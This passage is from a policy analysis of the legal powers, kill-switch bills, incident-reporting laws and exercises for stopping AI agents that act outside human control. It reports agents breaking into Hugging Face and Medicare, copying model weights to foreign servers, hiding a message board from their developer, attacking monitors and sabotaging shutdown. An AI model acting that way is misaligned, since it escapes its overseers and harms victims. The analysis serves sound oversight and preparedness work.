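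It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user receives answers but never the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Commerce might reply that access amounts to an export because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as handing it over.

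A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The customer had few other arguments because export law exempts such decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the letter (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Export law would fit a case in which an agent copied its model's weights to a server abroad better than it fitted this dispute, because the technology itself would leave the country. But a licence requirement binds the developer and has no effect on a copy that has already left.

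The president's emergency economic powers are a worse fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. An agent from a laboratory in California is hard to describe as a largely foreign threat, even if it rents a foreign server. The act also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and Harvard Law Review notes that a model and its answers arguably qualify.

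The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. The Commission may first hold a structured discussion with the company, which makes sense for a model with a dangerous flaw but would be too slow for an agent moving between servers. As introduced in November 2025, the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have let ministers direct essential services, data centres and IT suppliers when a cyber threat endangered national security. This power could cover a data centre where an agent was running, whatever the agent's goal, but not every developer.

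### Deleting software from someone else's machine

US investigators have used Rule 41 warrants to remove malicious software, such as Qakbot, from private computers. The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying, but judges have accepted removal as part of a seizure. With an AI agent, there is again doubt about whether there was a crime. A warrant also has to describe what investigators may seize, which is harder when an agent's harness looks like ordinary business software.

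Private companies have less freedom than the police. Lawfare describes a traditional "hack back" as a victim getting into the attacker's systems to retaliate, and says the CFAA has always been the main legal obstacle to such operations. Its article is about a White House programme to authorise some of them. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security will each choose one of the programme's two directors. Without such authorisation, a developer that broke into a stranger's computer to delete its own agent would be accessing that computer intentionally, whereas the agent's break-in lacked that intent.

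A cloud company can usually suspend a server under its contract with the customer. This is probably the fastest lawful way to shut down an agent in most cases, but the company has to be willing to act. CEPA, a think tank, says that a company hosting an agent may have direct technical control that no government has, and argues that governments should define thresholds for intervention.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets a minister, as a last resort, authorise the Australian Signals Directorate to enter a company's systems and alter or delete data during a serious cyber incident. The company must be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself, and the prime minister and defence minister must agree. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. Because the test depends mainly on the danger and the company's response, the power could plausibly cover an AI agent acting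 without human direction, but only on systems connected with critical infrastructure.

### Restricting networks

The US president can close or take over cable and telephone networks under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. A national emergency is enough for radio stations. An American company's agent would not count as a war or a threat of war unless another state was involved. The government must pay fair compensation for networks it takes over.

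Calling in soldiers would not avoid these limits. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly allowed it. Congress has done so for insurrections, among other cases, but an AI agent acting outside human control isn't an insurrection. The National Guard has more freedom while it is under a state governor's command.

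Federal quarantine law lets health officials destroy infected articles as well as restrict people, but the Public Health Service Act applies to communicable diseases, and no ordinary reading of that term includes software. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked health officials from using the act to halt evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, holding that the measure was too far removed from controlling the disease. Given that ruling, the Court would be very unlikely to let officials use the act against a computer program.

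The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 comes closest to a power that applies whatever the cause of an emergency. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to communications, money, food, water, energy, transport or health services. The regulations can allow property to be confiscated or destroyed. They must be necessary and proportionate, and they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Even with approval they last at most 30 days, though the government can then make new ones. But the threshold is high, and the government did not use these powers even during COVID-19.

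For smaller problems, the UK's Communications Act 2003 lets a minister order the telecoms regulator to suspend or restrict a network to protect public safety or national security.

The table sets out the US position.

| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | Review | An agent nobody directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Grand juries and prosecutors | Suspicion of a crime | A judge, if the recipient objects | Probably covered |
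| Enter a computer | FBI, with a warrant | Probable cause | A judge beforehand | Covered early on, then doubtful |
| Order a stop | CISA, over civilian agencies | A threat to an agency's systems | No routine review by a judge | Covered, but developers are not bound |
| Order a stop | Commerce, through exports | A risk to national security | Limited court review | Covered only if something leaves the country |
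| Delete software | FBI, with a warrant | Probable cause | A judge beforehand | Covered early on, then doubtful |
| Restrict cable networks | The president | War or threat of war | Courts, afterwards | Very unlikely |

### The forty rented servers under US law

Suppose the developer in the invented case is American, as is the engineering firm whose login the agent used to rent forty servers abroad. The firm reports the strange bill to the FBI.

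On the first day, the FBI can treat this as an ordinary theft of a login. With the firm's permission, it can get the firm's own records without a warrant. The cloud company's records are harder to get. If US courts have jurisdiction over the company, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires it to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. Otherwise the FBI needs help from the host country. Under US agreements with the UK and Australia, investigators can send some demands for evidence of serious crime directly to companies in the other country. With most other countries, prosecutors use mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one government asks another to collect evidence. This often takes months.

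The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, offers a quicker way to stop evidence from disappearing. Its members maintain 24-hour contact points, and one government can ask another to have data preserved while the formal request goes through. This keeps the data from being wiped but does not give the FBI access to it.

A Rule 41 warrant would add little. The provision for concealed locations doesn't apply because the cloud company knows where its servers are, and the provision for damaged computers in five US districts doesn't fit forty rented machines abroad. Even if a judge signed the warrant, it would give no legal authority in the country where the machines are.

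The engineering firm's consent is much more useful. The account is in the firm's name, so the firm can ask the cloud company to suspend the servers and save the disks. The Budapest Convention also lets investigators in one member state access data in another with the consent of someone who has lawful authority to disclose it. If both countries are members, the FBI might be able to examine the servers without asking the host government, though someone could dispute the firm's authority over files that an agent put there. The treaty covers viewing and copying data but not deleting it.

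No US official has clear authority to order the developer to cancel the access key. The developer would probably cancel it if the FBI asked, because leaving the agent running would look very bad in court. This lack of authority would matter much more if the developer insisted that its agent was harmless, or if the agent had rented the servers under a false name, so that no customer could give consent.

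If the agent had also copied its model, deletion would be up to the cloud company or the host state. Most governments would consider it a breach of their sovereignty if foreign police deleted files from a server on their territory. The law is somewhat disputed, since the UK government argued in 2018 that no specific rule forbids every unauthorised cyber operation in another country. But a state that relied on the UK view would find it hard to object when other states carried out such operations on its own territory. This is another reason to ask the host state to act itself, ideally after agreeing in advance on what evidence it would need.

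### Bills for a shutdown power

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the United States a direct power to stop an AI model. Lieu argues that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, and that no rule requires developers to keep a working way to intervene. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he calls for "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The release adds that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. This criticism is fair, and the June order's doubtful legal basis is probably the best argument for the bill.

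The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to be able to shut down a system, cut off particular users or stop the model from answering. It would cover systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, from restricting some users to a full shutdown. The secretary would act through CISA and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order and that the government would get no direct access to its servers.

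Covered incidents include uninstructed conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. They also include sabotaging a shutdown, hiding something from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended, regardless of how much harm results. An undirected agent's conduct would therefore easily qualify, provided it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

That exception excludes most of the known incidents of 2026 from the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that the bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test and OpenAI had not released the model. One could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing",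 so lawyers could still dispute during an emergency whether the exception applies. The bill's text is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim in Lieu's press release that it addresses the problems of the Hugging Face attack. The simplest fix would be to end the exception as soon as an agent affects anyone outside the test.

Another gap in the bill is that its orders go to the developer or operator, so a cloud company that unknowingly hosts a copied model would probably receive none. Perez therefore proposes emergency authority over infrastructure, along with a duty to maintain the means to stop an agent wherever that is possible.

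By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Democrats will control Congress from January, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will have a new chance to regulate AI, perhaps with some Republican help. But President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and he could veto a bill.

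In September, Senator John Kennedy planned a kill-switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators expected none of these proposals to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would override state AI laws, so some people who otherwise want regulation might not support it.

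### Objections and safeguards

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a government kill switch would stop an intrusion in time. He thinks officials are more likely to misuse it, and that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), which quotes him, also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. But the bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face.

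Thierer's doubt about speed has some support. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. When an agent could have been stopped but wasn't, the obstacle was mostly technical, not legal. These figures are rough because the models had to judge from short reports what could have happened. They suggest that a duty to build a working off switch may be more useful than a power to order its use.

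The June order shows how a shutdown power could go wrong. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. The Brennan Center calls the ban chaotic. Because the letter gave no reasons, nobody outside the government could check whether the order was an honest judgement about a real danger.

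Approval by a judge is the usual safeguard against that, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not require it. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the secretary would have five days to answer, so an internal appeal could take a week while the order stayed in force. If the secretary didn't answer, the appeal would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington, which would have no deadline. Defying the order in the meantime could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from the model would lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

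The UK's rule for urgent equipment interference would be better. Officials could act first, but the order would end unless a judge confirmed it within three working days. The judge would need a technical adviser who worked for neither side, since the June dispute depended on how serious a software flaw was.

The bill also sets no time limit on shutdown orders. An order should expire after a few days, as emergency regulations do under the Civil Contingencies Act, unless officials show that the danger continues. Automatic expiry could be dangerous if an agent was waiting for it, so a judge should be able to renew the order on new evidence. The order should also state what the company has to prove before it can restart. In June, Anthropic got its models back in stages after training a filter against the demonstrated flaw. Perez considers this a useful example because most laws on stopping AI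 don't cover restarting it.

Having to compensate those harmed by a shutdown would make officials consider who depends on a system before they stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation. A hospital that lost its software because officials stopped the wrong model has a much stronger claim than a developer whose agent caused the emergency. Paying every company in full might make officials too reluctant to order shutdowns, so it would be reasonable to compensate outsiders like the hospital first, and developers only when the order was unjustified.

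People can also fail to use a power they have. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026 in which a man was caught in an escalator and later died. Riders walked past him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar choice in June and let the agents continue. The law should therefore protect an engineer or official who stops a system in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

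Surveillance is a harder objection to answer. Finding a stray agent may mean reading many people's prompts, files and account records, most of which have nothing to do with it. When Rule 41 changed in 2016, Senator Ron Wyden and other critics objected that one warrant could let the government search thousands of computers, many of them belonging to victims. A search for an agent could easily be that broad. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials demand documents and inspect a company's systems, and would exempt what companies submit from freedom of information laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets and customers, but it would also make overreach harder to discover.

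A judge can limit a search to particular accounts and dates, and require officials to delete unrelated data and tell the people affected. Officials could also start with records that reveal less, such as login times and server addresses, and ask for contents only if those records point to an agent. An independent inspector should review every order afterwards and publish the number of searches and shutdowns, how long they lasted and how many were mistakes. The inspector should also have access to the classified evidence, because in a case like the one in June it may contain the reasons for the order.

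## Coordination plans, reporting duties and tests of readiness

A power to stop an agent is of little use if nobody has decided who will use it, or if the officials who hold it hear about the agent too late. Since 2016, the United States has had a plan for dividing up the response to a major cyber incident, but it assumes a person is behind the attack.

### The US plan for a major cyber incident

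Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama signed in July 2016, divides the federal response to cyber incidents into three jobs that run at the same time. The FBI leads the investigation, called "threat response", in which its staff go to the victim, collect evidence and try to establish who was responsible. CISA leads "asset response", which gives victims technical help to protect their systems and limit the damage. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads "intelligence support", which combines what the government knows about the threat and identifies what it doesn't.

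Those three agencies lead the response to a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. They form a coordination group and bring in the agencies responsible for any critical industry affected, such as the health department if the incident hits hospitals.

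The directive still appears to be in force, since it has no expiry date and no president has publicly revoked it. CISA (2024) kept all three jobs, along with the affected organisation's own response, in a draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. That draft dates from the last weeks of the Biden administration, so it is only weak evidence of current policy. An administration can leave the directive unused. The Obama administration formed coordination groups under it several times, but the first Trump administration did not do so until December 2020, after hackers broke into several federal departments.

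A control incident fits this plan badly, because the plan provides for an attacker and a victim but has no obvious role for the developer. After the July attack, the FBI could have investigated and CISA could have helped Hugging Face, while intelligence agencies checked for a foreign government's involvement. OpenAI could switch off the AI and had most of the evidence, but it was neither a hostile hacker nor the organisation that needed help. The FBI would have had to treat it as a witness or a suspect. Lawyers usually advise suspects to say as little as possible, but containment requires the developer to talk freely within the first hour.

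Many control incidents would also fall outside the directive. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, involved no break-in and damaged no computer.

The government could fix much of this by adding a job to the plan, perhaps called source response. The job would be to deal with the developer, get the agent stopped and obtain the technical facts, while the FBI ran any criminal inquiry separately. NIST's AI centre has the right expertise and CISA has experience with emergencies, so the two would probably have to share the job. They would need a rule on what they pass to the FBI, since a developer that expects everything it says to reach a prosecutor will be slow to contact them.

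### The October guidance

The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 concern the developer and cover five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

A developer should give each agent only the access its task requires, connect it only to approved addresses and, where possible, run it on machines used for only one test. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls. They also recommend drills, outside auditors and a way for outsiders to report incidents. According to the National Law Review, a run should start or resume only once the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk. On-call staff at OpenAI made a similar decision in June.

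To detect an incident, developers should monitor the model, the harness, the machine and the network, and prevent the agent from accessing the logs. They should assume the agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor. During the response, people should verify the main facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Using a different family reduces the risk that a monitor makes the same reasoning errors as the agent.

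The guidance on recovery covers incidents that happen while a model is still in training, when the repair can affect what the model learns. Ordinary computer security does not have this problem. For example, punishing every action that a monitor catches might teach a model to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore want developers to recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.

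The developer should tell everyone whose systems the agent entered or exploited, including systems it only passed through on the way to its target, and should report to CISA and the police where the law requires. After that, it can voluntarily tell the AI centres at NIST and the NSA what the agent did without permission, why, and which systems it entered. This list is sensible for a company, but it does not specify which recipient would direct a response.

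The agencies have not described the guidance consistently. CISA said it was aimed particularly at powerful agents that developers have not released and that run with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. In a press release, the NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, and calls them especially important for defenders of military systems and defence contractors. The NSA also describes control incidents as actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off its own logging would count as a control incident under the guidance but perhaps not under this description, while a hijacked agent could count under the description but not under the guidance. If the two AI centres collect reports under different definitions, nobody will be able to add their figures together.

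The practices are voluntary, and critics usually complain that they neglect victims. The security executive who called the definition a blind spot points out in TechRadar that about half of the incidents he counted reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent when it was hit, yet the guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test agents. He also objects that the guidance's list of things to monitor omits identity, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens an agent uses to act on other people's systems.

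The guidance tells developers to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders, but it does not tell a hospital or a small engineering firm what to do before that notice arrives. These organisations would need much shorter guidance, with a phone number at the top.

A standards body, an intelligence agency within the defence department and a civilian cyber-defence agency wrote the guidance. No police or health agency was among them. The FBI could have advised on preserving evidence for a court, and a health agency could have advised on agents that control laboratory equipment or hospital systems. The guidance already goes beyond the three agencies' usual work, because it lists moving machinery without authority as a possible control incident.

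### What NIST and the White House are adding

The October guidance is part of a larger programme. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to work with industry to provide incident response teams with standards, good practices and equipment for AI, including "fly-away kits", the portable tools that a team takes to a victim's premises. NIST began this work in May 2026 at a workshop with more than 400 participants.

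*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), from that workshop, divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm caused by AI systems. Its working definition of the second kind required actual harm, so it would have excluded near-misses and agents that people stopped in time. The October definition, which doesn't require harm, is a clear improvement. The paper's examples included misuse by criminals, invented facts and failures in critical infrastructure, but no agent that broke into another company on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did two months later.

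NIST also plans a standing group in which people who manage AI incidents can compare experiences and hold exercises, according to MeriTalk. A separate group will work on monitoring and containing agents. NIST may also revise its advice on logs to cover what a model did and where its data came from. A response body can't reconstruct an incident without such logs, but workshop participants warned that prompts and tool records can contain sensitive information. NIST has set no deadlines for any of these plans.

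The Super Intelligence Force oversees AI development and safety whether or not a computer network is involved. This remit is broader than that of any agency in Directive 41, so the unit could handle the cases that the directive leaves out. But oversight differs from emergency response, and the unit would need staff on call and a clear relationship with the FBI and CISA before it could run a response.

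A unit in the White House could get a quick decision from the president, but a developer might also be able to phone him and get its agent switched back on. Sanger and Volz reported in September 2026 that some officials wanted to do more about AI safety but were afraid of getting ahead of Trump. A former CISA policy official told them that technology executives phone the president about policies they dislike, and that these calls have changed or stopped some of those policies.

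Congress has its own difficulty, since AI concerns the military, jobs and technology at once and no single committee is well placed to lead.

### Who has to report

NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated public body about a particular event. Developers already share some information voluntarily, but a response body depends on incident reports.

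California, New York and the EU have each passed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. The US federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) sets a 72-hour deadline for operators of critical infrastructure, counted from when they "reasonably believe" a reportable incident has occurred, according to the National Law Review.

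| Law | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
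| EU | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| CIRCIA | CISA | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure operator | 72 hours | When CISA's final rule takes effect |

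The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets more precise reporting deadlines than the Act does: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Stix and colleagues note that the code also lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess and reduce.

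On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack had been reportable everywhere and all these laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 23 July, the EU by 25 July and California by 4 August. But the attack was probably not reportable in California or New York, because nobody was hurt. The only likely ground for reporting it there is the clause on deceiving the developer, and OpenAI could have argued that the agents' secret message board did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. California's law limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The attack fits the EU's five-day category better, though OpenAI could have argued that the main model involved was a research model, which the AI Act may not cover.

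If the EU had treated the Medicare break-in as a serious breach, its AI Office might have received a report by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The false police tip and the visa applications would almost certainly have gone unreported. These laws mainly cover disasters, whereas the incidents of 2026 were warnings. None of the laws clearly requires an agency that receives a report to warn a victim abroad.

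CIRCIA has a different weakness, because it puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the incident, which may not know that anything has happened. A developer whose agent broke into a power company would not have to report this under CIRCIA unless its own systems were also critical infrastructure, though it could still tell CISA voluntarily. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require reports only from civilian agencies of the federal executive branch.

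The response to an incident report depends partly on which agency receives it. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes and runs a 24-hour warning centre. New York's financial regulator is used to receiving cyber incident reports from banks within 72 hours, and the EU's AI Office employs people who understand models. Of the three, California's office is probably the best at alerting people at any hour, and the AI Office the best at understanding the reports. A single federal desk could combine both skills, and would spare developers from having to work out which of several laws applied during an incident.

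### The UK's long-term risk

The UK plans for emergencies using a National Risk Register, which separates acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a sudden event, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, for which officials prepare a worst-case scenario and an emergency plan. A chronic risk builds up over years. The 2025 register lists AI as a chronic risk, as the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis told Parliament in February (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The technology department keeps a separate register of AI risks, which does include loss of control.

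The label suits the effect of AI on jobs but not a sudden event such as an agent breaking into a power company's systems. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) finds that the label leaves the UK with only one working way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis.

Another minister, Narayan, was asked directly in Parliament what coordinates preparedness for loss of control across government. In his March answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), he pointed to research by the AI Security Institute. Research is useful, but studying agents is different from being able to call in the police and the health service.

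The UK would probably treat an agent's break-in as a cyber incident and give it to the National Cyber Security Centre. According to POST, Parliament's science research office, the centre identified 429 incidents in its 2025 review and classed 204 of them as nationally significant. The centre has far more practice than any new body would, but its staff would have to divide their attention between agents, ransomware gangs and foreign states. A severity scale that measured only damage would also rank most of the 2026 incidents near the bottom, as happened in Australia.

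*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the UK has no effective system for reporting AI incidents. If a developer refuses to let the institute test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, wanted a law to change this. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* explains that the law would have made serious incidents reportable and let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models in a crisis.

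The government could act on this through its review of the Civil Contingencies Act, its main law for emergencies, on which it has asked for views (UK Government, 2026). It could also add a sudden AI incident to the register's acute risks, which would give officials a scenario to plan for without requiring a new law.

### China and contact across borders

China has gone further in putting AI into its general emergency system. Its authorities are extending a four-phase framework (prevention, warning, response and recovery) to advanced AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. When that paper appeared in November 2025, the prevention and warning phases still lacked concrete mechanisms. The paper suggests filling the gap with safety policies like those leading developers publish, in which a company commits to particular safeguards once its model reaches a set level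 of ability.

A general emergency system has an advantage here because police, soldiers and health officials already know their roles in it. But the officials who run it might not find out about an agent in time. Local officials and companies can be reluctant to report bad news to Beijing, as the early weeks of COVID-19 showed, and a written plan doesn't remove that reluctance.

The new US–China incident channel could help when an agent crosses from one country into the other. US officials could use it to tell China that an attack was an accident, but they have to know that first. If the developer takes 55 days to discover a break-in, as OpenAI may have done with Medicare, the channel will go unused for those 55 days. Both governments therefore need domestic incident reporting before the channel is much use.

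They also need to agree on when to call. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on an online forum, argues that escalation must happen early enough for other countries to help with containment, and that the triggers must work under real conditions. A trigger that requires proof of whose agent it was would not meet these requirements. A better one might be any sign that an uninstructed agent is running on servers in the other country, reported as unconfirmed. This would produce some false alarms, but a short phone call about a false alarm does far less harm than a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers.

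Other international arrangements mostly concern testing and discussion. A network of government AI institutes has tested agents jointly, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes its coordinating role as increasingly nominal since the United States withdrew from joint testing. Health agencies, by contrast, have for years had a duty to report serious outbreaks within 24 hours.

### Exercises

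In June 2024 CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through how they would respond as the organisers reveal a scenario. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours working through a simulated attack involving an AI system. A second exercise in September 2024 covered the financial sector, and CISA used both to write a playbook on how companies and agencies should share information.

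These exercises are now mainly of historical interest. The playbook, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, defines an AI incident as something that endangers an AI system, the systems connected to it or the information they hold. Participants were therefore practising for criminal attacks on AI. They could learn who would contact whom, which is still worth knowing, but not how to stop an agent whose developer had lost track of it.

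No publicly known successor takes a government through a control incident with the agencies that would respond. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) describes a one-hour role-play about a fictional AI system that fails in a high-stakes setting. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, designed the exercise to make participants face difficult decisions. It is long enough to show a manager that nobody knows who can switch a system off, but too short to test how long a shutdown would take.

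The RAND sessions in which people played the president's advisers came closest to simulating a loss of control. But they tested high-level judgement, and nobody had to obtain a log file or serve an order on a cloud company.

Health agencies test their readiness much more extensively. In April 2026, WHO held a multinational exercise, Polaris II, to test how quickly information and staff could move between countries in an outbreak. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests Polaris II as a model for AI.

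### A readiness assessment of 24 countries

That report also contains the broadest comparison of national readiness so far. The World Internet Conference is an organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the project. Contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other large AI companies.

The researchers looked for public evidence of 130 specific things in each country, such as a legal duty to report AI incidents or an emergency plan that mentions AI. They grouped these into 22 indicators and graded each country on each one, from S (the highest) to D. A grade of S or A means the country has "relatively stable arrangements". They deliberately gave no overall scores, so the study does not rank the countries overall.

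Only six of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Seven had them for exchanging information and running exercises across borders, and about ten had them for emergency response and review. Sixteen did well on monitoring, but that indicator covers lists of risks, regular reports and public warnings, so a country could get a top grade without being able to detect any agents.

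The combined figures have the same problem. Monitoring, early warning and response came second among the report's six broad areas, with 44% of grades at S or A, but most of those high grades came from publishing reports about risk. Only six countries had stable arrangements for registering AI systems and auditing what they do, which is closer to finding an agent outside human control.

Relying on public documents makes the grades easy to check, but it favours countries that publish a lot. The researchers acknowledge that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it. This matters especially for emergency plans, which governments often keep secret. They also excluded military uses of AI, so readers can learn little from the grades about what armed forces could contribute. Their evidence stops at 31 August 2026, before Australia learned of the Medicare break-in and before the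 October guidance.

Australia was one of the 24 countries. Its cyber-defence agency and AI institute would both count as evidence of readiness, but no document would have shown who would receive OpenAI's warning.

### What a test of readiness should measure

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* explains that much work on AI scenarios has had little practical effect because governments have plenty of predictions but nobody turns them into statements of what officials must be able to do. The paper derives the capabilities that each scenario would require and looks for those that are useful in many scenarios. A government could then begin with measures that nearly everyone accepts, before officials agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

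Four capabilities would be useful in almost any control incident: enough trained staff, access to the agent's logs, contacts who answer at any hour, and officials who have practised using their authority. The World Internet Conference's indicators cover all four, but only indirectly.

| Capability | Closest evidence in the 24-country assessment | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Budgets and training for civil servants | Count who could start work within an hour on a Sunday night |
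| Access to logs | Laws that require logging | Ask a developer for one agent's full record and time the reply |
| Round-the-clock contacts | Membership of international emergency networks | Phone without warning, at night, from another country |
| Rehearsed authority | Emergency plans and exercises that include AI | Time a practice shutdown from the first call to a signed order |

Keeping one person on duty at all times takes six people. A week has 168 hours, so covering it with 40-hour weeks takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. If each is on leave, ill or in training for a fifth of the time, that rises to 4.2 ÷ 0.8 = 5.25. A desk with one technical and one legal specialist always present would need about 11. A large country can afford this, and a smaller one could have specialists on call at home or share a desk with its neighbours. Finding 11 people who understand both agents and emergencies is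 harder, because AI companies pay much more.

A direct test also needs a difficult scenario. If the organisers name the agent's developer at the start and the developer cooperates, participants can skip the steps that failed in 2026. It would be better to begin with a vague email from a foreign company, or with three weak reports that reach different agencies on the same afternoon. The organisers should also make one key official unreachable. They should publish the times afterwards, without details that would help an attacker, because an agency that grades its own exercise in private has an incentive to call it a success.

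No publicly described exercise has yet put police, armed forces and health services through the same control incident. The hospital scenario would be a good first exercise because it involves all three. In it, an agent running on rented servers abroad disables a hospital's computers. Police try to establish who is responsible, a military cyber unit looks for the servers, and health officials move patients. Engineers want to wipe the hospital's machines, police want to preserve them as evidence, and doctors want to recover the previous day's prescriptions. The exercise would show which official can decide between them and how long patients have to wait for the decision.
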